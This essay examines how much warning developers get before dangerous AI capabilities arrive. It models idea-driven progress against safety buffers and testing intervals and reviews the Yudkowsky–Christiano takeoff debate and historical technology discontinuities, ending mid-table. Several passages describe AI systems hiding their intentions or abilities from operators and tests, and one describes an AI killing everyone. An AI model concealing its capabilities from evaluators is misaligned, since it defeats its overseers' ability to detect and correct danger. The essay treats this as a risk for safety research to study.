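# Warning Time for Dangerous AI Capabilities When Progress Comes from Algorithmic Ideas

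## What warning time is and how it is calculated

In AI safety, warning time is the time between the first recognised sign that a dangerous capability is near and its arrival. Such capabilities include coaching a novice through making a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Several companies that build the most advanced AI models test for these capabilities and have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model comes close to having them. Strengthening safeguards takes time, so the companies need some warning to keep this promise.

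How much warning to expect before a dangerous AI capability arrives depends on where progress comes from. AI models improve partly because developers use more computing power, which grows along trends that can be measured and extended. They also improve because researchers find better methods, and a better method may turn up next month or not for years. If much of the progress comes from new methods, a dangerous capability could arrive well before the trend predicts, perhaps between one safety test and the next. Part of this risk can be calculated once a few terms are defined.

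### Scaling, ideas and a common unit

*Scaling* means improving a model by using more computing power, data or parameters (the numbers set during training) with a largely unchanged method, such as by training the same kind of model on ten times as many chips. An *algorithmic idea* is a new method that gets more capability from the same computing power or data. One example is the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, which replaced an older kind of neural network for text called the LSTM.

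Sources use "scaling" differently. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first version of a safety policy the company has since replaced, includes algorithmic improvements in the term. Data improvements are also hard to classify. A better way to filter or generate training text is an idea, while adding more of the same text is scaling. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

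Computing power, or "compute", is a common unit for the two. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to define the *compute-equivalent gain* of an idea. If a model trained with an amount of compute C has the idea added, and a model without the idea would have needed an estimated C′ to do equally well, the gain is C′/C. In one of the paper's examples, a second model picks the best of many candidate answers to maths problems. With that help, a model of 6 billion parameters beat one of 175 billion that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain on that test was above 26.

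The same idea can produce different gains at different model sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where training with the new method on compute C/f(C) matches training with the old method on compute C. Because the gain can vary with scale, a small experiment can understate or overstate an idea's effect in a large training run.

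*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that gets four times as many chips and finds an idea that makes its algorithms five times as efficient has twenty times the effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, a factor of 25 from better algorithms multiplied by 300,000 from more computing power.

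Factors multiply, which is awkward for a calculation about dates. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can express the size of an idea as the number of months the field would need, at its average pace, to gain as much.

### Four things that need not jump together

A major algorithmic idea may have no effect on the world for a while. It helps to distinguish the stock of ideas, effective compute, measured capability and real-world harm, because a jump in one may not lead to a jump in the next.

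The usual model calculates effective compute by multiplying algorithmic quality by training compute, so an algorithm ten times better always raises effective compute tenfold. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this model on the ground that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large scales. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, new ideas go unused until someone accumulates more compute. The supply of chips would then determine when a dangerous capability arrives, and outsiders can monitor that supply. But this alternative is a limiting case, and many ideas need little or no extra compute.

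Measured capability can jump while effective compute grows smoothly. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes in 60%. Someone who tests only the whole task sees a sudden jump even though the underlying skill improved gradually. As Epoch AI points out, developers can also tune a model to the benchmarks (the standard tests), which can raise its scores and overstate what it can do elsewhere.

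Warning time, as used here, ends when a dangerous capability arrives. Harm may come later or never, depending on who can use the model, what they want and which safeguards stand in their way. Capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), and companies have therefore built their safety policies around capabilities.

### Thresholds, the buffer and the time to respond

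The *danger threshold* is the level of capability at which a system could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. The *alert threshold* is a lower level that signals a system is near the danger threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these "critical capability levels" and "alert thresholds". The *safety buffer* is the distance between the two thresholds, and the *evaluation interval* is the time, or the growth in compute, that a developer allows between full capability tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a buffer of a factor of six in effective compute and an interval of a factor of four.

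An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have stated safeguards in place, or stop work, if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes these commitments at length.

Warning time W is then a subtraction:

W = date of danger − date of alert

The date of alert is the day someone recognises the sign. A system may cross the alert threshold just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. If capability grows at a steady rate g, it takes b/g to cross the buffer b between the alert and danger thresholds. With tests at interval T, up to T of that time can pass before anyone looks, so the warning time W is between b/g − T and b/g. W is negative when the danger comes before the alert.

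Tests also miss some dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats a test result as a lower bound on what a system can do. In its model, every level of danger has a test sensitivity, and the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. A system barely over the threshold will therefore probably go undetected, and detection becomes likely only as the system moves further past it. Poor tests thus delay the alert even when they happen on schedule.

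The *response time* R is the time it takes to put adequate safeguards in place once a warning is recognised. A warning is useful only if W exceeds R. Some responses are quick, such as withholding a model from release, but others are slow. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that security strong enough for systems two levels above its models at the time would need new research and several years of planning. No testing schedule measured in months gives that much notice, so a developer in this position would have to begin work long before any alert.

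### Abrupt progress and fast progress

Progress is fast when the curve is steep, and abrupt when the curve breaks from its recent trend. A *discontinuity* is an extreme break, a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Fast and abrupt progress both shorten warning time, but they require different precautions.

Suppose a buffer lasts nine months at the current pace and the developer tests every six months. If progress becomes four times as fast but stays smooth, the system crosses the buffer in two and a quarter months and may be dangerous long before the next test. A developer who tracks the rate of progress can still adapt, and testing every month would restore at least five weeks of notice. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if the rate of progress has made its buffer inadequate. If the interval between tests is set in effective compute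 instead of months, tests automatically come sooner as progress speeds up.

None of this helps much if progress jumps abruptly, because the trend doesn't steepen beforehand. For example, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* treats a tripling of the pace of software progress as the danger threshold and a doubling as a warning sign. This works if the pace rises gradually from double to triple. Forethought concedes that a sudden jump would leave little time between the two, in which case the warning sign fails.

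Faster progress shortens warning time, but it does not automatically shorten the time needed to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats it as plausible that automated research will accelerate AI development until there is very little calendar time to react. It proposes using AI to speed up safety work as well.

### Where an idea can give notice

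A new method passes through several stages on its way into a finished system, and each can provide warning. Researchers may publish the method, and they or others may get a good result from it in a small experiment. A developer may then use it in a large training run and let staff use the resulting model before releasing it.

The *idea-to-capability lag* is the time between the first of these stages and a system that uses the idea at full strength. It can be long. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a forum post, notes that two years separated the Transformer paper from GPT-2, which it describes as the first large model of its kind. Anyone who had understood the paper's importance on the day it appeared would have had those two years. But warning time, as defined, requires a recognised sign, and hardly anyone recognises a paper's importance that early.

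Warning time also depends on the observer, because companies need not publish their methods. When a company keeps a method secret, its own staff may have notice from the first small experiment, while a government or a rival learns of the method at release, when the capability already exists.

Some ideas skip most of the stages. Davidson and colleagues studied techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and some techniques needed none. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), even actors with few resources could use such enhancements. In these cases, the model has already been released when the idea arrives, and there is no large training run for anyone to notice. Davidson and colleagues conclude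 that developers should treat the result of a capability test as a lower bound and could keep a buffer by setting their safeguards to start below the worrying level.

### A model with ideas arriving at random

A simple model gives a rough sense of how large the buffer must be. Capability grows steadily at rate g, and ideas also arrive at random at an average rate r, each immediately raising capability by an amount J. The arrivals follow a Poisson process, the standard description of events that happen independently of one another, so the chance of a new idea doesn't depend on when the last one came. The number of ideas N in an interval of length T has an average of rT, and the chance of exactly n ideas is exp(−rT)(rT)ⁿ/n!.

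Suppose the latest test found the system just under the alert threshold. It passes the danger threshold before the next test if steady growth and new ideas together cover the buffer:

P(gT + sum of J ≥ b)

If steady growth alone cannot cover the buffer but a single idea can cover the rest, the system passes the danger threshold without an alert whenever at least one idea arrives. The chance that no idea arrives is exp(−rT), so the chance of passing without an alert is 1 − exp(−rT). In this case, the buffer's exact size does not affect the result.

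### A worked illustration

These numbers are invented to show how the model behaves. One unit of capability is the average progress made in one month. The buffer is 9 units, tests happen every 6 months, and the system was just under the alert threshold at the last test.

If progress is completely steady, the system is 6 units into the buffer at the next test, and the alert goes off with 3 months left.

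Now suppose half of the progress is steady, at half a unit a month, and the other half comes from ideas. Steady growth covers 3 units in the six months between tests, so ideas have to supply the remaining 6 for the system to go undetected. If ideas are small, averaging six a year and worth 1 unit each, an average of three arrive between tests, and at least six are needed. The chance of that is 8.4%. If ideas are large, averaging one every two years and worth 12 units each, the average pace of progress is the same, but one idea is enough, and the chance is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22.1%.

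The developer can test more often or widen the buffer. The table gives the chance of reaching danger with no alert under each policy.

| Illustrative case | Test every 6 months, buffer of 9 | Test every 3 months, buffer of 9 | Test every 6 months, buffer of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly steady progress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half from small ideas (six a year, 1 unit each) | 8.4% | about 0.02% | under 0.0001% |
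| Half from large ideas (one in two years, 12 units each) | 22.1% | 11.8% | 2.6% |

Testing twice as often nearly eliminates the risk from small ideas, because eight of them would now have to arrive within three months, but it only halves the risk from large ones. To reduce the risk from large ideas to 1% through frequent testing, a developer would have to test nearly every week.

A wider buffer helps only once it exceeds 15 units, the amount that steady growth and one large idea together add in six months. Any buffer from 9 up to 15 units leaves the chance of the system crossing it between tests at 22.1%. Beyond that the chance drops sharply, because the system needs two large ideas between tests to cross the buffer. With a buffer of 18 units, a single large idea leaves the system inside the buffer, where the next test will detect it. The drawback is that the alert goes off much earlier,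 in most cases long before it is needed.

Assuming that the system was just under the alert threshold at the last test understates the risk from large ideas a little. If the system starts 5 units below the threshold instead, a large idea can still carry it past the danger level. If no large idea comes in the first six months, steady growth leaves the system below the alert threshold, so it remains exposed for another six months. The chance of danger without an alert therefore rises from 22.1% to 39.3%. For small ideas, the same change lowers the chance from 8.4% to about 0.6%.

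Notice must exceed response time for the response to be finished in time. Assume the original buffer of 9, a test every six months, and work that continues at the same pace after an alert. If the response takes one month, wholly steady progress always leaves enough time, while progress through small ideas leaves too little in 14.2% of cases and progress through large ideas in 25.3%, including cases with no alert. If the response takes five months, the order reverses. Steady progress never leaves enough time, and small ideas leave too little in 79.8% of cases, compared with 36.8% for large ideas.

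This is because, for the same average pace, progress that depends on rare large ideas is slow most of the time. Its median warning time in this example is over ten months, compared with three months under steady progress. Progress from ideas therefore doesn't always give less warning. Large ideas make warning time more variable, so having no warning and having plenty both become more common. This hurts a developer whose buffer and tests would have been enough under a steady trend, but may help by chance if the developer's arrangements were too slow even for that trend. Developers can't plan on such luck.

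### Why many small ideas look like a trend

In both worlds, ideas contribute 3 units on average between tests, but the total varies more when ideas are large. Its variance is rTJ², which gives a standard deviation of 1.7 units for small ideas and 6 for large ones. If the average contribution stays fixed, the variance rises in proportion to the size of a single idea. If each small idea were split into ten, so that sixty arrived in a year, the chance of danger without an alert would fall from 8.4% to about one in a million. On a graph, such progress would look like steady growth, because the individual surprises would be small and would average out.

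A smooth record of algorithmic progress is therefore only partly reassuring. It is good evidence that small ideas account for much of the progress, but weaker evidence that large ones do not happen. If a very large idea comes once in ten years on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in any given decade, and progress over that decade will look like a smooth trend. The chance of one arriving in any given six months is still 4.9%.

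The assumption that the timing of new ideas doesn't depend on the timing of past ones is also a simplification, and probably an optimistic one. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, tracked new records in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. One of their datasets covers 385 AI tasks and more than 10,000 algorithms. In all nine fields, records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to go on without one, and a run of recent records made another more likely soon. The number of records also varied far more from task to task than it would if records arrived independently. Yin and Wang attribute the pattern to a mix of radical changes and small refinements, in which each success makes room for further improvement.

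Their data do not fit the model above exactly, because they measure waiting times in attempts rather than months and count every record, however small. The clustering still matters. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* gives other reasons to expect it: breakthroughs share the same inputs of money, chips and talent, and one can help to bring about the next. Suppose that in the small-idea world, half of all six-month stretches are quiet, with one idea expected, and half are busy, with five expected. The average is still three, but the chance of danger without an alert rises from 8.4% to 19.2%, close to the figure for large ideas.

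### What the calculation needs from evidence

The results of the illustration depended on numbers that only evidence can supply, above all the size and frequency of ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* includes a rough impression from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that companies frequently find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and once in a while about 10 times. How many months of progress each gain is worth depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, the gains are worth about 1, 3.6 and 12 months. The smallest and largest are the sizes used in the worked illustration. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same gains are worth half as many months, so a buffer of a given number of months protects against more of them. The risk from large ideas depends most on how often they occur, which "once in a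 while" leaves vague.

The other unknown is the idea-to-capability lag. The model assumes that each idea takes effect at once, which is the worst case. If a large idea instead delivers its 12 units evenly over a year, as developers learn to use it and build it into bigger models, it adds 1 unit a month to the half-unit of steady growth. A single idea that arrives after one test can then no longer carry the system across a 9-unit buffer before the next test, so the alert goes off. It gives between zero and four months' notice, depending on when the idea arrived between the tests. The figures would be close to those in the table if the lag were a few weeks, while a lag of several years would make even a very large idea look like a somewhat steeper trend.

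## The dispute over whether AI advances in jumps

AI safety researchers argued about the size, frequency and lag of ideas long before anyone had much data on them. The best-known argument is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that AI would transform the world gradually, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in written messages, and Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) resumed the debate two months later.

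In Yudkowsky's main scenario, economic growth stays near its usual rate until one AI system becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and does so. Anyone relying on economic statistics would get no warning.

### How much a single idea can do

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery in a human brain but less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made farming, chemistry and spaceflight all possible. He infers that some small changes in design produce enormous gains in ability, and that AI researchers could come across one.

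This claim is about the size of ideas, which the compute-equivalent gain may not capture. In the second debate, Yudkowsky imagined Google publishing a technique that looks like a 20% improvement. Another project then adapts it so that an AI system can keep learning while in use, which had not worked at all before. Ranked by its measured gain, the technique would be among the routine improvements.

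Christiano replies that apes' abilities in science and engineering came late and then developed quickly because natural selection never favoured apes for having them. He argues that AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful, so if general intelligence is useful, they will build crude versions of it as early as they can. Yudkowsky answers that this explains why AI might develop differently without showing that it will, and that the existence of humans shows such a jump is possible.

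Christiano's reply also applies better to some capabilities than to others. He notes in the essay that a technology's features often change rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them. Developers work hard on coding, so his argument implies gradual progress there. But they are not trying to make models better at coaching a novice through building a biological weapon. That ability would be a by-product of other improvements, and it could arrive abruptly even if Christiano is right about the capabilities developers are aiming for.

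### Crowded fields

Christiano also claims that large jumps are rare wherever many capable teams compete. If a capability is valuable, many people will try to build it, and they will use up the easy gains. Six months before anyone could raise the money for an AI that could take over the world, someone would have raised half as much for an AI that could only transform it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky points out that it added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano thinks such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a field from individual programmers, and that even this one amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects companies to have invested hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before AI is close to transforming the world, which would leave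 no area as neglected as Go had been.

Both men said this assumes that the research leading to the most powerful AI will be in the busy mainstream. Christiano expects far more people to be working on it than worked on language models in 2021. A commenter on the second debate objected that the boundaries of a "field" are arbitrary. When the Wright brothers flew, almost nobody was working on heavier-than-air flight, but a fair number of people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any jump, one can say that the winning approach was its own field and that hardly anyone was working in it.

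Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it before it overtakes. He made an exception for large private projects. If a company puts 20 person-years of work into a system before announcing it, outsiders see a jump even though the company's staff saw steady improvement.

He was also less certain than he may sound from his arguments. In the comments, he gave about a 30% chance that the economy would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes.

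### Precursors that warn nobody

Christiano's simplest argument is that before an incredibly intelligent AI there will probably be a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky accepts that this is usually true in some sense but denies that it helps, because a precursor can contain nearly all the ideas behind the final version and have almost none of its effect. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it became critical. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than their final machine.

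People may also misread a precursor that does work. Yudkowsky expects operators to conclude that an AI system is well behaved if it partly understands what they object to and avoids doing it in front of them. A system that could hide only 95% of its intentions would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would catch it. The first visible misconduct would then come from a system that could hide everything. He also doesn't trust the public to react to an obvious alarm, since governments did not respond to Covid by building vaccine factories as fast as they could.

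Christiano's best answer is that if a system can improve itself to a dangerous level in a day, then a precursor that existed years earlier could have done so in a month. The precursor would therefore have set off the process, which would have run more slowly.

Yudkowsky's counterexample was running speed. Humans could not travel faster than cheetahs until very late in their history, so an investor who cared about speed would have kept breeding better cheetahs until humans had almost overtaken them. General intelligence might look just as unprofitable until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied that even mediocre general intelligence has one very profitable use, which is speeding up research, including AI research. He said the key question is whether an AI that can replace human researchers comes an hour or two years before the dangerous one.

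Yudkowsky's objection is strong against any warning that depends on profits, headlines or economic growth, but weaker against deliberate testing. The physicists who built the first reactor knew how close it was to criticality because they counted neutrons as they added each layer. A capability test can likewise record partial success at a task long before the skill has any commercial value. But a system that hides its abilities from its operators can also hide them from a test.

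### A prediction that could be checked

For most of their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a near-term event they disagreed about. They came closest with EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky presented the result as a refutation of Christiano's view, since on a naive comparison the gain in data efficiency might have been as large as 2,000 times.

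The writer Gwern then estimated the real gain at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, which would make this one ordinary. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so outsiders had not overtaken it. Yudkowsky conceded the point but added that even progress that comes in jumps looks slow nearly all the time. He expected Christiano to be right in most weeks, but thought that once every year or two he himself would win back more than he had lost.

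Such evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a large jump in any year is 20% on the jumpy view and 5% on the smooth view. A year with a jump multiplies the odds in favour of the jumpy view by four, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. It therefore takes about eight years without a jump to cancel the effect of one year with a jump.

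### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

More than three years before this debate, AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies, reviewed the case for a jump near human-level AI in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The group had verified only about five past technological jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. It found no convincing reason to think such a jump was more likely for AGI than for other technologies, though it called the question open.

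AI Impacts gives the same answer as Christiano on human evolution, and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group pool its discoveries. If so, the comparison with chimpanzees provides little evidence about what one improved brain, or one improved AI model, could do alone.

Another argument is that intelligence may depend on a single key insight, so whoever finds it will advance enormously in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It would take the argument seriously if there were both strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

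According to the argument from surplus computing power, searching for a good AI design takes more computation than training it, and training takes more than running it, so by the time someone finds the design, there will be enough chips to train it immediately and run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts answers that those chips would already be running slightly worse AI, so the new copies would add little. It grants that surplus chips could amplify a jump with another cause.

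That concession matters because the reply assumes a slightly worse predecessor. If a key insight has no useful predecessor, the surplus chips have nothing comparable to replace, and the two arguments are much stronger together than alone.

### A different paradigm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, combines the two in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He defends something close to an older scenario in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. He expects this to come from a kind of AI that learns more as the brain does, rather than from large language models. He thinks the brain's method has a fairly simple core.

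His central prediction is that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that existing models cannot, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work before it outthinks humans in essentially every field. Even at the upper end, thirty people could do that work in a year. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years from the scenario *AI 2027*.

Byrnes explains the short lag by comparing how language models and brain-like systems learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful while their understanding is still shallow. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system would look irrelevant for most of its development and become useful only when nearly finished. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is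 a lot of money to be made, but gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the fullest reply, in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, and developers to combine them with language models and train them on human data. This would spread the gains over time. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. One could explain the core of modern language models in 30 pages, but they took many years to reach their present level. Greenblatt also expects the first useful version to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than a human brain, so it would need a very large cluster of chips.

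He supports this with figures from Go. AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, probably needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. How much warning that gives depends on how much computing power the skilled version already needs. A 300-fold increase would take years if that version needs the largest cluster in the world, but if it runs on a few machines, its developer could rent 300 times as many within weeks. Greenblatt accepts that existing data centres would make the scaling faster, so his reply depends on his guess that early versions will be inefficient.

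Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps by itself, the brain must consist of many separately useful parts, and researchers should find some of them early. Someone answered that a person copying the parts of a steam engine may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that his claim allows for weak early versions, as long as they do nothing that existing models cannot. Under his definition, warning time shrinks as language models improve, because a rival method can improve for longer before it does anything they cannot.

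The frequency of new paradigms is hard to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark ideas behind today's models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The average gap between those four is a little under five years. If such ideas arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one in any six months is about 10%. But the list was chosen in hindsight, and a landmark idea doesn't necessarily produce a jump. Christiano, for example, doubted that the Transformer is even visible on a graph of translation quality over time.

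### Reliability that crosses a threshold

A capability can also arrive with little notice when no large idea is involved. Steady gains in reliability can suddenly make a long task practical, as with the ten-step task described earlier. The table gives figures for a hypothetical task of 100 steps, all of which must go right, assuming errors are independent.

| Errors per step | Chance of completing the task | Chance that ten test attempts all fail |
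|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 99.8% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 84% |
| 2% | 13% | 24% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 61% | about 0.01% |

If the error rate halves every six months, the model goes from failing almost always to succeeding in most attempts within 18 months.

A model may become dangerous before it becomes reliable. At an error rate of 4% per step, a tester who runs the task ten times will probably see no successes, but a user who can make 41 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Where failed attempts have few consequences, as may be true for someone trying to break into many computers, a model that looks hopeless in a short test could already be dangerous. Testers can reduce the problem by measuring the error rate on each step, which falls steadily down the table. Forecasts based on that rate would still be rough, because real errors tend to cluster and models can correct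 some of their own.

AI Impacts doubts that thresholds cause jumps in anything people value. If guns became a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, makers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such guns would therefore be very expensive, and buyers would get little more for their money than before. But bullet speed would still jump, and a capability test measures something more like bullet speed than value for money. High cost would offer some protection by limiting who could use a dangerous capability at first.

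AI Impacts also notes that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them. Experts can do the steps that an AI gets wrong, so they get gradually more help as it improves. Novices can't, so they may get no useful help until the AI can do nearly all the steps by itself.

Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, may be an example. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), a lifelong software engineer, says that they began to work extremely well within a few months and that he now rarely looks at his own code. To him, the systems did not feel fundamentally different from early chatbots.

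### AI that speeds up AI research

The other route is feedback, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines by supposing that AI systems could do all the work of AI research. A company could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve AI software, the better software would let the same chips do more research, and so on. But discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against the feedback.

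To judge which force is stronger, Forethought compares how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measured by the number of human researchers. If efficiency has grown faster, each doubling of effort has produced more than one doubling of efficiency. With automated researchers, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so the next doubling comes sooner. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. Once research is automated, much better systems could then follow within months, on a fixed stock of chips and without any single large idea.

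Accelerating progress can severely shorten a safety buffer. At a constant six months per doubling of efficiency, a buffer worth three doublings lasts a year and a half. As an illustration, if the first doubling took six months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take a little over two years. After that, the same buffer would last about seven weeks.

The feedback could slow because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and because training each new model can take months. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms also make experiments and training runs faster and reduce the computing power they need. That is plausible, but Forethought's historical figures come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. If many past ideas could be discovered only with larger experiments, or helped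 only in larger models, software would improve more slowly once the supply of chips stopped growing.

On this route, the two sides of the 2021 debate are closer than they seem. Christiano expects AI to double the speed of the whole field, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. He predicts smooth progress that eventually leaves very little time to react. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors and grows if it produces 1.001. Forethought's model has a similar threshold. But a generation of AI models lasts months, compared with a tiny fraction of a second for neutrons, so the early stages should be slow enough to measure, at least for people inside the company developing the models.

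### Evidence that would favour each side

Christiano said in 2021 that it would seriously challenge his view if a major AI application came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. His view would be supported if new methods had a long record of starting out worse than the old ones and attracting money before overtaking them, or if AI visibly accelerated research for years before it became dangerous.

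Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, as Christiano complained, because it allows for almost anything until near the end. Christiano predicted a series of poor but gradually improving coding assistants that would greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. The coding agents of 2026 fit that prediction, and Christiano deserves more credit for having committed to it. The agents don't refute Yudkowsky's view, since he said at the time that he couldn't claim to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

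By late 2021, Yudkowsky still thought a small group with a small budget might overtake the large laboratories, but this was no longer his main expectation, because so many recent results had come from using enormous amounts of computing power.

In early 2026, in the *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes withdrew his prediction that language models would "plateau", since they could keep improving in some respects while remaining weak in others. He said that if he had been forced to guess in advance, he would probably have underestimated what they can do. He still expected a new paradigm, and still held that language models struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data. Original discoveries by language models, on questions no human had answered, would count against that claim. His account of the lag would gain support if a small team built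 a system outside the language-model tradition that did what the best language models could not, and the system then surpassed human experts within a few dozen person-years.

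## Surveys of past technologies and algorithms

When AI Impacts reviewed the arguments about AGI, it knew of only about five past jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. By April 2020 it had found dozens. Its collection, a separate sample by another researcher, and two surveys of computer algorithms allow a rough estimate of how often large jumps happen.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured discontinuities. For each new record, they estimated the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years at that rate would have produced the same gain. They then subtracted the years that had passed since the last record, and the remainder was the size of the discontinuity. A sudden gain equal to a century of progress therefore doesn't count as a discontinuity if the previous record had stood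 for a century.

Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, messages crossed the ocean by ship. The fastest crossings averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of about 0.211 knots a year. The cable carried a 140-character message at the equivalent of 455 knots, 441 more than the fastest ship. At the old rate, ships would have needed 2,087 years to gain that much. Subtracting the two years since the 1856 record gives a discontinuity of 2,085 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

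The calculation assumes that ship speeds rose linearly. If they rose exponentially, at about 1.7% a year, the same jump equals only about 200 years of progress. The result also depends on message length. Katja Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a 98-word message took 16 hours to send, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a bigger one "large". Many historical records are too sparse or erratic to show where a trend was heading, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and those that did are called "robust".

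### Ten jumps of more than a century

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the regularly updated main page of an AI Impacts project, covers 38 trends. Grace, one of the project's main researchers, reports on 37. Ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity. Another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones, but in 48 of those the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable.

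The table lists the ten. The causes are a rough sorting, since several events had more than one.

| Event | Record | Jump, in years | Main cause | Earlier signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 8,500 | Much larger build | None in the data |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 | Much larger build | Warships were growing at an accelerating rate |
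| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New idea | Telegraphs on land, a failed cable in 1857 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | New idea, improved | The 1858 cable, a failed attempt in 1865 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Much larger build | None identified |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | New idea | Sixteen years of powered flight |
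| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 | Much larger build, using a new design theory | None identified |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 | New physical effect | The discovery of fission |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | New idea | Rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft |
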